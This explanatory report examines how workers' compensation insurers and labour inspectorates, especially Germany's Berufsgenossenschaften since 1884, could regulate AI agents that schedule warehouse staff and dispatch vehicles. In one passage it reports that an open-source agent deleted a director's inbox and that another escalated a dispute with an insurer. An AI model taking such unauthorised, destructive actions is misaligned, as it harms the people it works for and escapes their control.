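# Workers' compensation insurers and occupational safety bodies as regulators of workplace AI agents

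## How workplaces are insured and inspected, and what AI agents do in them

Workers' compensation is compulsory insurance that employers pay for, and it covers injuries and diseases that arise from work. A labour inspectorate is a public authority that checks whether workplaces comply with safety law and can order changes or penalties. Most industrial countries have had some version of both for about a century or longer, and in that time insurers and inspectorates have dealt with steam boilers, unguarded presses and forklift trucks. Firms have now begun to use AI agents, which are software that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions without a person approving each one. An agent that sets the pace of a shift or sends a vehicle down an aisle can contribute to an injury, so it concerns both insurers and inspectorates.

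### The compensation bargain

Before compensation laws, a worker hurt on the job had to sue the employer and prove negligence. The employer could argue that the worker had been careless, that a colleague was at fault, or that the worker had known the risk and accepted it. Many claims failed because of one of these defenses.

Legislatures replaced lawsuits over workplace injuries with an exchange that Americans call the grand bargain. In the American version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Workers' Compensation* (2020), workers receive cash and medical benefits regardless of fault, and survivors of workers killed on the job receive cash. These benefits are the exclusive remedy, which means that an insured worker mostly cannot sue the employer.

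Workers' compensation is no-fault, so a warehouse worker who falls because she was running gets the same benefits as one who falls because the floor was broken. States generally pay about two thirds of the lost wage, according to WorkCompCentral's *Workers' Compensation*, normally up to a weekly maximum, while medical care comes without deductibles. Workers get nothing for pain and suffering, which is often a large part of a court award. The Congressional Research Service's *Workers' Compensation* (2016) puts total benefits for 2013 at $63.6 billion, split almost evenly between medical care and cash, and employers' costs at $88.5 billion.

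The bar on lawsuits has gaps. PropertyCasualty360's *Challenges to the grand bargain of workers compensation* (2015) explains that nearly every state makes a narrow exception for injuries that an employer causes by an intentional act. Some states require only that the employer's actions were "substantially certain" to injure someone. Texas lets employers stay out of the system, and NAIC (2022), the association of American insurance regulators, notes that workers can sue those employers. The bar also doesn't protect outside companies, so a worker can still sue the maker of a defective machine, and perhaps the vendor of a defective agent. That could matter a good deal, because the deployer (the firm that puts an agent to work) has often bought it from someone else.

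### Who insures and who inspects

American law mostly separates insuring workplaces from inspecting them. *(Re)assessing the Grand Bargain* (Spieler, 2019) describes a preventive regulatory structure separate from the compensation system. In Florida, for example, employers buy policies from private insurers, and inspectors from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) visit private workplaces. In other states the inspector may be a state agency. According to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, 27 states run their own safety programmes and OSHA enforces the rules in the rest. Under this arrangement, the insurer knows a firm's claims, but only the inspector, who does not handle claims, can issue legal orders.

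Germany gives insurers more of the work of inspecting workplaces and setting safety rules. A Berufsgenossenschaft is a statutory accident insurer for one branch of industry, run jointly by employers and employees. The one for trade and goods logistics, the BGHW, insures many warehouses, sends its own inspectors into them and can issue binding safety rules. State labour inspectorates also inspect workplaces.

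Washington State and British Columbia go furthest in combining compensation insurance with safety inspection. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Keep Washington Safe and Working* compares the agency to a large insurance company. The agency runs the compensation system, writes and enforces safety rules, and inspects about 5,000 workplaces a year. It also gives about 2,500 free consultations to employers who ask for help. The exception to the combined system is about 400 large employers, which insure themselves under the agency's supervision. In British Columbia, WorkSafeBC's *What we do* lists no-fault insurance, safety standards and site inspections among the functions of a single body, funded by employers' premiums and investment income. WorkSafeBC's *Who we are* puts its reach at 2.7 million workers and about 285,000 employers. The practical attraction of combining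 the functions is that a cluster of back injuries at one warehouse shows up as claims in the same organisation that can send an inspector.

Great Britain has no real equivalent of the grand bargain. The state pays a modest no-fault benefit for lasting disablement, but to get more, an injured worker has to sue the employer and show fault. The law requires employers to carry private liability insurance so that they can pay if the worker wins. Insurers pay these claims and may advise their customers, but they have little official role in safety regulation. The Health and Safety Executive and local councils inspect workplaces, and councils are responsible for most warehouses that store retail and wholesale goods.

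### What counts as an AI agent

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) acknowledges this and adopts one that stresses goal-directed action with limited external control. The definition in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) is probably the most useful for safety purposes. It describes an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a sequence of actions, where a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the system runs.

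*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an AI agent as working in a loop of three steps, which are gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. Suppose a warehouse manager tells an agent to get all of Friday's orders out by six o'clock, and nobody has scripted how to do it. The agent reads the order book and the staff rota, moves two people from packing to picking, and checks the count half an hour later. If the count is short, it tries something else, such as a higher target or an extra van.

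A chatbot, by contrast, returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) did not count ChatGPT alone as agentic, but would count a system that searched for papers, filtered them and summarised the findings from one high-level request. The brand name is a poor guide to whether a system is agentic, since the same model can be used in a chat window or connected to tools that place orders.

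A fixed automation script takes actions, but along a path its programmer chose. "If stock falls below 200, order 500" runs the same way every time, and a safety engineer can read and test it in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so its full path can't be reviewed beforehand, and the risk of any step can depend on the steps before it. An industrial robot is a physical arm or vehicle, usually with a programmed task and a guarded space to do it in. An agent has no body, though it can send commands to a robot.

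The people who build and configure an agent decide how much freedom it has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. A warehouse could let its agent reorder cardboard unsupervised but require a supervisor's approval before the agent changes anyone's shift.

### How many firms use agents

Most official statistics count AI of every kind, so they give only an upper limit on how many firms use agents. In Germany, Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least ten employees use AI, up from 26% a year earlier. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, found that 35% of firms of that size used AI in June 2026, but only 10% of those users described their use as extensive. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux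 and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because large firms are more likely to adopt AI.

Figures for AI agents are scarcer and look contradictory. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a British government survey from early 2025, found that 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, or roughly 1% of all businesses. The second wave, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), is based on 3,503 interviews between January and April 2026. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that overall AI use had doubled to 32%. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a McKinsey survey, found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than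 $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year before, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

Much of the gap between 1% and 40% comes from who answered and when. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of whom worked at organisations above the billion-dollar line, so the result is not a count of firms. The British survey sampled businesses in general, most of which are small, and its agent figure is more than a year old. Agents have probably become common in large organisations and remain unusual in small ones.

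Warehouses are behind some other parts of business in adopting AI agents. Respondents to the McKinsey survey most often scaled agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, and Bonney and colleagues found that distribution, production and sourcing were the functions least likely to use AI. Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026), from Finland's statistics office, reports that 71% of wholesale firms use AI, compared with 36% in transport and storage. Still, overall use in Finland rose by 17 percentage points in a year. Company figures may also miss AI tools that staff use on their own, and an employer cannot assess the risks of tools it does not know about. The ONS found that 55% of working people used AI for work or education, compared with 35% of businesses.

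### Four routes from an agent to a worker

A warehouse firm with 200 staff might use one agent to schedule shifts, set pick rates (the number of items each worker must collect per hour), dispatch vehicles and place orders with suppliers. This is more ambitious than most firms' deployments in 2026, but each part is plausible by itself.

An agent directs people's work when it writes the rota and sets the pace of work. A faster pace means more bending and reaching per hour, and a late shift followed by an early one means less sleep. Constant monitoring and excessive workload are also psychosocial hazards, which are features of work that can harm mental or physical health. Scheduling is a natural task to give an agent. PYMNTS's *Small Businesses Find Their Next Hire May Be an AI Agent* (2026) opens with the co-owner of a cleaning company who used to spend hours each week deciding which crew went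 where.

When the agent dispatches driverless trucks, it controls machines that can hit people, a familiar workplace danger. It might route a truck through an aisle where two people are clearing up a spill, because nobody entered the spill in the system. Investigating such an accident takes different evidence from investigating a fall off a ladder. *Is workers' comp ready for AI in the workplace?* (Snape, 2026) quotes an EY consultant who expects claims to depend increasingly on sensor logs, manufacturers' data and software faults.

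For office staff, the agent is more like a colleague. The firm's transport planner used to build the whole delivery plan, and now the agent builds it and passes her the cases it cannot resolve. Compensation insurers will probably recognise this arrangement from their own offices. For *Artificial Intelligence in Workers' Compensation*, Savych and Thumula (2025) interviewed 34 people from insurers, state agencies and other organisations in the field. The interviewees talked about AI mainly as a tool for processing claims and saw agents as the next major development. They hoped AI would free claims adjusters to concentrate on severe cases. That may well be better for injured workers, but handling only severe cases would also make the adjusters' days harder, and the interviews were not designed to measure that effect.

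An agent that orders from suppliers deals with parties outside the firm. Writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li recounts how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, and how another OpenClaw agent escalated a dispute with an insurance company. In both cases it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Li regards it as a settled legal principle that an agent is not a legal person and that its owner is responsible for its acts. But workers' compensation does not pay for the money a supplier loses by shipping goods on a mistaken order. Such orders can also create physical hazards in the workplace, for instance if the agent orders twice the usual number of pallets and the surplus ends up in front of a fire exit. Whether a given harm is a compensable work injury is a separate legal question.

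The routes also interact. When a supplier delivers late, the agent raises the afternoon pick rate and sends out more trucks, so tired people and moving vehicles share the aisles. An inspector who examined only the trucks would miss this hazard.

### Risk assessment, the hierarchy of controls and moral hazard

Safety law in the European Union and Britain requires employers to carry out a risk assessment. The employer identifies what could hurt people, judges how likely and how serious the harm is, chooses measures, records the result and reviews the assessment when the work changes. For the warehouse, this means asking what the agent can set in motion as well as whether the software works. Knowing when to review the assessment is difficult because a vendor can update the underlying model without anyone at the warehouse changing a setting.

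The hierarchy of controls ranks safety measures, broadly by how little they rely on someone doing the right thing every time. Removing the hazard comes first, for example by abolishing individual pick targets. Engineering comes next, such as a ceiling on the rate that the agent has no permission to change, or a sensor that stops a truck when a person steps in front of it, whatever the agent has ordered. Below that are organisational measures like job rotation and longer breaks, and at the bottom are instructions and protective gear. A line in the agent's prompt telling it not to overwork people probably belongs at the bottom too. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes internal guardrails as checks that developers instruct the agent to apply to its own behaviour, so they count as instructions in this ranking, while taking away a permission is closer to a physical guard.

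Employers have less incentive to prevent injuries when someone else bears the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose a faster pick rate saves a warehouse $200,000 a year and causes two more back injuries. The firm keeps the saving while the insurer pays for the injuries, and exclusive remedy removes most of the threat of a lawsuit. Where employers share costs through a common fund, a principle that AWCBC's *Historic Compromise* calls collective liability, other firms pay most of the bill. An AI agent could make this worse even if the manager means no harm. If its task is to cut the cost per parcel and injury costs are recorded in an insurer's accounts, its data will include the saving but not the injuries. The firm still has some incentive to take care, because it loses two experienced pickers and a premium based on its claims can make it bear part of the cost.

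## Accident insurers with the power to make law: Germany since 1884

German accident insurers have been able to make safety rules, inspect workplaces and set premiums by risk since 1884. Few countries have let one body hold all three powers for so long. Detailed statistics survive from the first thirty years.

### The liability law of 1871 and its replacement

Germany first tried to deal with factory accidents through lawsuits. After several mining disasters in the late 1860s, including a shaft collapse in Saxony that killed 101 people, the Imperial Liability Act of 1871 made firms pay for some accidents. Railways were liable regardless of fault, but in mines, quarries and factories the injured worker had to prove that the owner had caused the accident by an act or omission. The provincial government in Düsseldorf wrote in 1877 that this burden of proof made the law illusory in most cases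 (quoted in Guinnane and Streb 2012, *Incentives that Saved Lives*). Employers also disliked the Act and complained of generous judges. One steel director said that a worker who sued ended up either a pensioner or a beggar.

The Accident Insurance Act of 1884 replaced these lawsuits with compulsory insurance. At first it covered people who earned up to 2,000 marks a year in mines, factories, shipyards and similar workplaces. It insured almost three million workers in 1885 and 9.2 million by 1914. A permanently disabled worker received two thirds of previous pay, a widow 20% of her husband's pay, and each child 15% until the age of 15. Health insurance funds, to which workers contributed, paid for the first thirteen weeks after an accident. In return, the Act barred private claims against employers. Costs per accident seem to have fallen. One insurer under the new Act spent about 182 marks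 per accident in 1886, while a private liability insurer had paid more than 500 marks in 1882. The comparison is rough because the two may have covered different kinds of accident.

The Act assigned the insurance to the Berufsgenossenschaften, mutuals owned by the firms they insured. Germany's makers of musical instruments formed a single national mutual, and the iron and steel industry formed eight regional ones. Only firms had votes, and larger firms had more. A firm with 20 workers had one vote, a firm with 1,000 had 18 and a firm with 10,000 had 108. The Imperial Insurance Office, a government regulator, supervised the mutuals, and their premium schedules needed its approval.

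To prevent accidents, each mutual could charge higher premiums for more dangerous work. It could also issue safety rules, appoint inspectors to check compliance and fine firms that broke the rules.

### How a mutual divided its costs

A mutual added up what it had spent in a year and then divided the bill among its members. To do this, it assigned every plant to a risk class, and each class had a risk figure. In the smelting and rolling mill mutual of Rhineland-Westphalia, the figure in 1886 was 25 for lime works, 50 for blast furnaces and 100 for firms that put up iron bridges. Multiplying a plant's wage bill by its risk figure gave its contribution units, and a firm paid the same share of the mutual's costs as it had of all the units:

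C = E × (W × G) / (sum of W × G over all members)

C is the firm's contribution, E the mutual's total spending for the year, W the firm's wage bill and G its risk figure. In Guinnane and Streb's example, a firm has 100 units in a mutual with 1,000. If the mutual spends 50,000 marks, the firm pays 5,000, regardless of how much of that spending its own accidents caused. For most of the period, the average mutual collected about 1.6% of its members' wages.

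The risk figure came from the accident record of the whole class. At first the mutuals weighted accidents by their rough cost: 10 for a death, 30 for permanent total disability, 15 for permanent partial disability and 1 for a temporary injury. A death counted for less than a total disability because a widow's pension cost less than a disability pension. Wool-spinning mills had 72 deaths, 12 total disabilities, 652 partial disabilities and 109 temporary injuries between 1885 and 1893, which gives a weighted sum of 10,969, or about 52 per thousand workers. From 1896 the Imperial Insurance Office made the mutuals use actual spending per mark of wages instead of these weights.

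Many firms did not understand that the figure was set for the whole class rather than for each plant. In 1893, eight years into the system, the board of one engineering mutual still had to explain to members why a plant without accidents paid the same rate as others in its class.

### Why firms had little reason to prevent accidents

If a firm with a tenth of the contribution units had an accident that cost the mutual 3,000 marks, its own contribution would rise by 300 marks and the other members would pay the remaining 2,700. Most firms had a far smaller share. In 1914 the eight iron and steel mutuals averaged about 6,000 establishments each.

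Guinnane and Streb use a simple model to work out the effect on prevention. In it, g is the expected cost of accidents per worker, and e is the amount by which the firm's safety measures reduce that cost. The measures cost v(e) per worker, and each further improvement is more expensive than the last. A firm that pays for all its own accidents bears g − e + v(e) per worker. It keeps improving safety until reducing accident costs by one more mark requires spending one mark on safety, where v′(e) = 1.

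If the firm instead belongs to a class of n firms that all pay the class average, lowering its own accident costs by one mark per worker lowers the average by only 1/n of a mark. The firm therefore stops adding effort much earlier, where v′(e) = 1/n. If nothing the firm does can change its risk figure, the condition becomes v′(e) = 0 and the firm makes no effort.

Suppose, for example, that cutting accident costs by e marks per worker requires spending v(e) = e²/200 marks per worker. A firm that pays for its own accidents would spend 50 marks per worker to cut those costs by 100 marks. In a class of 50 firms, it would cut them by only 2 marks.

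In the model, the 1871 law represents full liability and the 1884 system represents the cases with weaker incentives. This probably overstates what changed in 1884, because outside the railways the old law made firms pay only when a worker could prove fault. The comparison between large and small risk classes doesn't depend on how the model represents the 1871 law.

The formula had two other drawbacks. A firm could lower its contribution at once by cutting its wage bill, so the system encouraged firms to replace workers with machines. Payroll-based premiums have the same effect today. A warehouse that replaces ten planners with an AI agent pays less for accident insurance, even if the agent makes the remaining staff's work more dangerous. The formula also made labour too cheap in firms more dangerous than their class average, and the model predicts that such firms would hire more people.

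The 1884 Act offered a remedy by allowing surcharges and discounts for individual firms. Modern experience rating, which adjusts a firm's premium to its own claims, works on the same idea. Most boards did not want to use these surcharges and discounts. The board of the north-western iron and steel mutual said in 1914 that discounts would bring many applications and cause only discontent.

### More risk classes

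Because the boards would not rate individual firms, the Imperial Insurance Office pressed them to make the classes smaller. Firms in a smaller class resemble each other more, and each has a larger effect on its own future premium, so in the model, effort rises as n falls.

The smelting and rolling mill mutual resisted adding more risk classes for over a decade. In its 1897 figures, smelters of metals other than iron had a statistical risk of 25 and gun drillers a risk of 56, yet both groups paid contributions based on a figure of 35. The Office asked for 26 classes in the schedule that began in 1900. When the mutual refused, the Office offered to settle for 13. The mutual refused again, complained that the Office was interfering with its right to govern itself, and went from six classes to seven. It moved to 33 classes in 1910, and by then its board was using the Office's arguments. One southern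 iron and steel mutual later reached 69.

Voting power also affected the classes. A few firms that operated steamrollers belonged to the south-western iron mutual because they fitted nowhere else. In 1909 the mutual proposed a risk figure of 23 for them, although their accident record implied about 15. The steamroller firms asked for 8.5, lost the vote heavily and appealed to the Office, which got the figure down to 16. The first firms in a branch to use AI agents could face a similar problem, because they would have too little claims history to contest a high figure and their competitors would benefit if they paid more.

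### The dispute over old accident data

From 1896 the Imperial Insurance Office required every mutual to calculate its risk figures from all accidents since its foundation, so by 1910 a steelworks was still paying partly for accidents from the 1880s. The engineering and small iron industry mutual of Rhineland-Westphalia objected most. In 1896 it openly broke the requirement and proposed figures based on only three years, because its new safety rules had made older data a poor guide. In 1904 it wrote to the Office that every risk figure is made "not for the past, but for the future". In 1915 the smelting and rolling mill mutual also complained that electricity, new machines and better accident prevention had changed the risks.

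The figures support the mutuals. In iron and steel, serious non-fatal accidents fell from 5.8 per thousand workers a year before 1909 to 4.7 in 1910. The Office appealed to the law of large numbers, which says that an average becomes more reliable with more observations. Guinnane and Streb call this faulty statistics. Once the machines have changed, adding years of old data only gives a more precise estimate of the old risk.

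The delay also weakened prevention. A premium schedule ran for three to five years, so a firm that installed machine guards saw no reduction in its premium until the next schedule, and even then its earlier accidents made the reduction smaller.

AI agents would make this problem much worse. Steelworks replaced their machines over decades, whereas a vendor may change the model behind an agent every month. A warehouse with 200 staff and a serious accident rate of 5 per thousand a year, close to that of the steelworks of 1910, would have about one serious accident a year. Most versions of its agent would be replaced before anyone was badly hurt, so the warehouse could not tell from its own claims whether the March version was more dangerous than the February one.

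An insurer with a thousand such warehouses would see roughly 80 serious accidents a month. That might be enough to notice a large change if all the warehouses updated at the same time and the claims files recorded which version was running. A Berufsgenossenschaft is well placed to pool data across a whole branch. But with a schedule fixed for three years, it would act on the result far too late.

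### Safety rules and what happened to accidents

The second tool was safety rules, which could require every firm to take a specific precaution, such as covering its gears, instead of leaving each firm to decide how to reduce accidents, as premiums did. The Imperial Insurance Office came to rely on rules because the premiums worked poorly. It could also study accidents across many firms, which a production manager had little time to do. In 1890 it reported that almost a quarter of serious machinery accidents happened at transmission belts and gears. Gears had injured 731 workers, and most of those gears had no cover. The Office recommended covers and railings, and a rule that workers change belts only when the machine is off or running slowly.

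Firms often ignored such rules, so the mutuals spent more on inspectors. Between 1900 and 1914, spending on safety rules and inspection nearly doubled as a share of contributions. Fines stayed very small. In 1913 the average mutual collected almost 6,000 marks in fines, or 51 marks per million marks of wages, while contributions ran at about 16,000 marks per million. Fines alone probably changed little, and inspectors' visits and advice may have had more effect.

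Deaths declined slowly, and serious non-fatal accidents fell by about half between the mid-1890s and 1914. Minor accidents rose enough to push up the total rate, which turned down only after 1907. In 1914 it was still 9.7 accidents per thousand insured workers, more than double the rate of the system's first years. Because the total combines these different trends, it can make the system appear to have failed to prevent accidents.

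The rise in minor accidents is difficult to interpret. Firms could hardly hide a death, and a worker could challenge the classification of a serious injury, but a bruise might go unrecorded. Part of the rise may also reflect improved safety, with some accidents causing minor injuries instead of serious ones. Within mutuals, a 10% fall in serious accidents went together with a 4.5% rise in minor ones. Growth in dangerous industries explains little of the rise. Guinnane and Streb recalculated the national rate with each mutual's share of workers held at its 1886 level, and the result barely changed.

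They then tested which tools reduced accidents. Their first set of regressions, based on 1,943 annual observations of 68 mutuals, compares each mutual with itself over time and adjusts for whatever affected all mutuals in a given year. In years when a mutual spent more on enforcement, it had fewer accidents overall, fewer deaths and fewer serious injuries. Among the 49 mutuals with data on risk classes, neither the number of classes nor the ratio between the highest and lowest risk figure had a statistically reliable effect.

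These comparisons can mislead because a mutual may hire inspectors in response to rising accidents, which would make inspectors look useless or even harmful. To address this, the second set of regressions uses instrumental variables. It predicts each mutual's policy from the number of past accidents it was still paying for and the number of workers it insured in the previous premium period. The table shows the estimated effects on the two kinds of accident with the most reliable records.

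| Change in policy | Fatal accidents | Serious non-fatal accidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% more risk classes | 7.9% fewer | 12.2% fewer |
| 10% more spending on enforcement | 1.5% fewer | 1.8% fewer |

The ratio between the highest and lowest risk figures again had no clear effect, and neither policy reduced the total number of accidents. More enforcement was associated with more minor accidents, perhaps because inspectors improved reporting.

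The evidence for inspection is stronger than the evidence for risk classes, even though inspection's estimated effect is smaller. Enforcement mattered under both methods, while the number of classes mattered only under the second, where Guinnane and Streb concede that their instruments are probably weak. A more basic problem with the instruments is that a mutual still paying for many old accidents may have had members with old machines, which would go on injuring people whatever the mutual's policy was.

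These estimates come from the 2012 working paper. The *Journal of Economic History* published the study in 2015 under a more cautious title, *Incentives That (Could Have) Saved Lives*. The new title fits the findings better, because most mutuals adopted the effective measures late and under pressure.

### What insurers can do today

Book VII of the Social Code now governs German accident insurance. Section 15 lets insurers issue accident-prevention regulations, sections 17 to 19 cover inspections and orders, and section 209 covers fines. Employers and employees have held equal numbers of seats in the Berufsgenossenschaften's assemblies since the 1950s, so employees, who face the hazards, also vote on the rules.

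ecomed-Storck's *Das Vorschriften- und Regelwerk der Unfallversicherungsträger*, a handbook chapter, describes how a regulation comes about. An expert committee writes a model draft and sends it to the federal labour ministry. The ministry consults the federal states and gives preliminary approval. The insurer's delegates' assembly then votes, and the text goes back to the ministry for final approval. Once the insurer has published it, the regulation binds every member firm and every insured person.

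Even an agreed text takes months to become law. DGUV Regulation 1, the basic regulation on prevention, is named after the umbrella association of German accident insurers. The model text dates from November 2013. Unfallkasse Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Unfallverhütungsvorschrift „Grundsätze der Prävention“ (DGUV Vorschrift 1) vom November 2013* (2014) records that this public-sector insurer's assembly adopted it in July 2014, with effect from October. The BGHW, the warehouse insurer, had it in force by August. A regulation that named particular AI models would probably be out of date before it took effect, so a useful one would have to set limits that apply to any model.

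Insurers use their own claims data to help choose which firms to inspect. According to DGUV's *Unsere Art der Überwachung* (2022), they look at compensation payments, accidents, occupational diseases and firm size. Inspectors may arrive unannounced, and they usually begin with advice.

If advice fails, an inspector can issue an order to the individual firm, which takes effect at once if danger is imminent. Behrendsen, Braband and colleagues (2023), in *Zwangs- und Bußgeld*, stress that the order must state precisely what the firm has to do. A vague order is unlawful, and the insurer can't enforce it. An order to "make the scheduling agent safe" would presumably be too vague, while an order to stop the agent from raising the pick rate above a stated number might be precise enough.

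The insurer can back an order with a coercive payment or a fine. A coercive payment of up to €25,000 is meant to make the firm comply. The insurer can threaten it repeatedly, in rising amounts, until the firm obeys, but must then stop collecting. A fine punishes a breach that has already happened, up to €10,000 if it was intentional and €5,000 if it was negligent. These fines are trivial for a large logistics company, and repeated coercive payments are the more serious threat.

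Orders work badly where conditions keep changing. In an example from Behrendsen and colleagues, an inspector orders a firm to fix a hazard in one area of a building site, and by the next visit the crew has moved to another. The firm has not disobeyed the order, so the insurer cannot fine it. If the firm has broken a regulation that itself carries a fine, the insurer can fine it without a prior order, even after the firm has corrected the breach.

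Like the building site, an AI agent may change before an inspector returns. The vendor may update the model, or the agent may move the dangerous traffic to another aisle. Individual orders would therefore often arrive too late, which is a good argument for a binding regulation on agents.

### Binding regulations and recommendations

German insurers publish four kinds of safety document with similar names, and only the first in the table is legally binding on member firms. The table is based on ecomed-Storck and KANBrief's *Das Vorschriften- und Regelwerk der Unfallversicherungsträger* (2012).

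| Document | Numbers | Legal force | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation (*Vorschrift*) | 1–99 | Binding on member firms and insured people | Sets duties and protective goals |
| Rule (*Regel*) | 100–199 | Recommendation | Explains how a firm can meet its duties |
| Information | 200–299 | Recommendation | Gives advice for a branch, task or group |
| Principle (*Grundsatz*) | 300 and up | Can bind the insurers themselves | Standardises procedures such as tests |

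DGUV Regulation 1 requires employers to consult the state's and the insurers' rules when they choose safety measures, though an employer may do something else if it protects people equally well. DGUV's *Grundsätze der Prävention* (2025), the rule that explains Regulation 1, expressly states that DGUV rules create no legal presumption of compliance. ecomed-Storck, by contrast, describes rules roughly as if following them proved compliance.

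The number of binding regulations has fallen. Each insurer used to have its own set of regulations, many of which overlapped with state law. Since Parliament rewrote section 15 in 2008, an insurer may regulate only where this is suitable and necessary for prevention and state safety law has not already settled the matter. State ordinances have replaced the insurers' regulations on noise and occupational medical examinations, among others. Insurers have also withdrawn their regulation on welding.

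KANBrief lists the cases in which accident insurers can still regulate. They can make rules for people whom state safety law does not directly cover, such as some pupils and students. They can fill in details that state law leaves to them, as DGUV Regulation 2 does for company doctors and safety specialists. They can also act where state law contains only general requirements and no state committee exists to spell them out, or where a hazard is too specific to one sector for the state's rules.

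A regulation on AI agents would most likely have to use the last of these openings. The BGHW might argue, for example, that agents which set pick rates and dispatch trucks in the same aisles create a hazard specific to warehouses. The ministry could reply that agents are spreading through every industry and that a general problem should be handled by state law. A narrow regulation would therefore have a better chance of approval than a broad one.

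Switzerland gives its main accident insurer less power to make rules. Suva, a public insurer run with employers' and employees' representatives, covers roughly half of Swiss employees, mostly in more dangerous industries such as construction. It can order safety measures after an inspection and raise the premiums of firms that break safety rules, but the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, issues the binding ordinances. Suva could therefore act against a dangerous agent in a particular firm without being able to make a general law on agents for its members.

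### What the insurers have issued on AI

As of late 2026, German accident insurers do not appear to have issued any binding regulation specific to AI. They have produced research, advice and training. In an overview in DGUV Forum's *Digitalisierung und KI im Arbeitsschutz* (2026), Ulrich Zilz of the wood and metal insurer BGHM describes the insurers' tasks as identifying hazards specific to AI, providing guidance and adapting their courses. He points to work on standards committees and research projects as ways to influence manufacturers. The same issue has articles on machine safety and on mental strain caused by AI.

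The DGUV's risk observatory, which looks for trends that will affect safety at work, has identified AI as one of the most important. Klüser (2025) summarises its findings in *DGUV-Risikoobservatorium* and lists hazards including personnel software that collects data on workers in real time, reduces their control over their work and pressures them to perform. Possible results include musculoskeletal disorders, exhaustion and more accidents. The DGUV's research institute also has a competence centre for AI and big data, which helps insurers plan and carry out their own AI projects and answers questions from politicians and researchers, but has no power to regulate.

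Lack of expertise may be a bigger obstacle than lack of legal authority. Klüser writes that insurers must train their inspectors in AI and build up knowledge in their testing bodies. The safety specialists inside firms also have little professional experience with AI. Of the 277 the BGHM surveyed at its events in 2025, about 32% reported some use of AI in their own safety work and 8% reported heavy use, well below their private use. Assessing an agent that runs a warehouse also takes much more expertise than using a chatbot.

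DGUV Regulation 1 does not mention agents, but it already applies to firms that use them. It requires a risk assessment, forbids employers to issue unsafe instructions, and forbids insured people to follow them. If an agent tells a picker to fetch a pallet from an aisle where driverless trucks are moving, the message is most plausibly the employer's own instruction, because the firm gave the agent the job of directing her. The regulation would then forbid the firm to send the message and the picker to obey it, though in practice she may have no way of knowing that the trucks are coming.

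## Insurers that set safety conditions by contract

American accident insurers can decide which firms to insure and on what terms, though they cannot issue binding safety rules as German ones can. Where the law or a lender requires insurance, a firm that can't get it may have to close, so an insurer's terms can have much the same effect as regulation.

Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* groups insurers' work into seven activities: pricing by risk, choosing whom to insure, designing the contract, managing claims, offering loss prevention services, funding research and education, and dealing with public regulators. An insurer could use most of these on a warehouse whose AI agent sets pick rates and dispatches driverless trucks. It might refuse cover if the agent can raise pick rates without limit, or make cover conditional on a fixed ceiling. It might also send an engineer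 to check that the ceiling works, accept only trucks certified by an independent laboratory, and pay for research on work pace and back injuries. Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) points out that aviation insurers have long tied cover to airworthiness and pilots' qualifications. A similar clause could limit the warehouse to agent versions the insurer has reviewed.

### Boilers, cotton mills and electrical equipment

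Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century because owners let them corrode, ran them at too high a pressure or let the water run low. Engineers and mill owners in Manchester set up an inspection association in the mid-1850s, and boiler insurers followed within a few years. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company received its charter in 1866, a year after the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people.

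The Hartford company sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors examined boilers inside and out, tested the safety valves and told owners what to repair, and the company could cancel the policy of an owner who did nothing. Much of the premium paid for inspectors rather than claims, and the company itself lost money if an inspector overlooked a crack. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, traces insurers' inspections of all kinds back to this business. He quotes the economist Victor Goldberg, who found it attractive because the inspector's pay depends on the inspection's success.

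Insured boilers seem to have exploded less often than uninsured ones, although owners who paid for inspections were probably more careful to begin with. The country still had several hundred boiler explosions a year around 1900, when many owners had no insurance and so were not bound by insurers' safety conditions. Engineers published a national boiler code in 1915, states wrote it into law, and boilers became much safer over the following decades. Many states now accept inspections by licensed insurance inspectors in place of their own.

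Logue notes that boiler policies typically pay for the broken machine and lost business, not for injured people. Workers benefited anyway, because preventing boilers from bursting also prevented injuries. The risks of property damage and injury also overlap for a driverless truck, which might hit either a rack or a person, but not for a pick rate that wears out workers' shoulders without damaging any property.

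The New England factory mutuals began after an insurer refused to lower the premium for Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island textile mill owner who had spent money on protecting his mill from fire. In 1835 he and other mill owners founded the Manufacturers Mutual Fire Insurance Company to insure one another. The company accepted only well-protected mills, inspected them regularly and returned unspent premiums to its members. Similar mutuals followed, and they and the original company later promoted thick timber floors without hidden cavities, and then automatic sprinklers.

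By the early twentieth century, members paid a small fraction of what mills had once paid per dollar of insured property. Rates fell partly because buildings improved and partly because insurers refused to cover bad ones, which compulsory insurance cannot do. It is difficult to separate the two effects.

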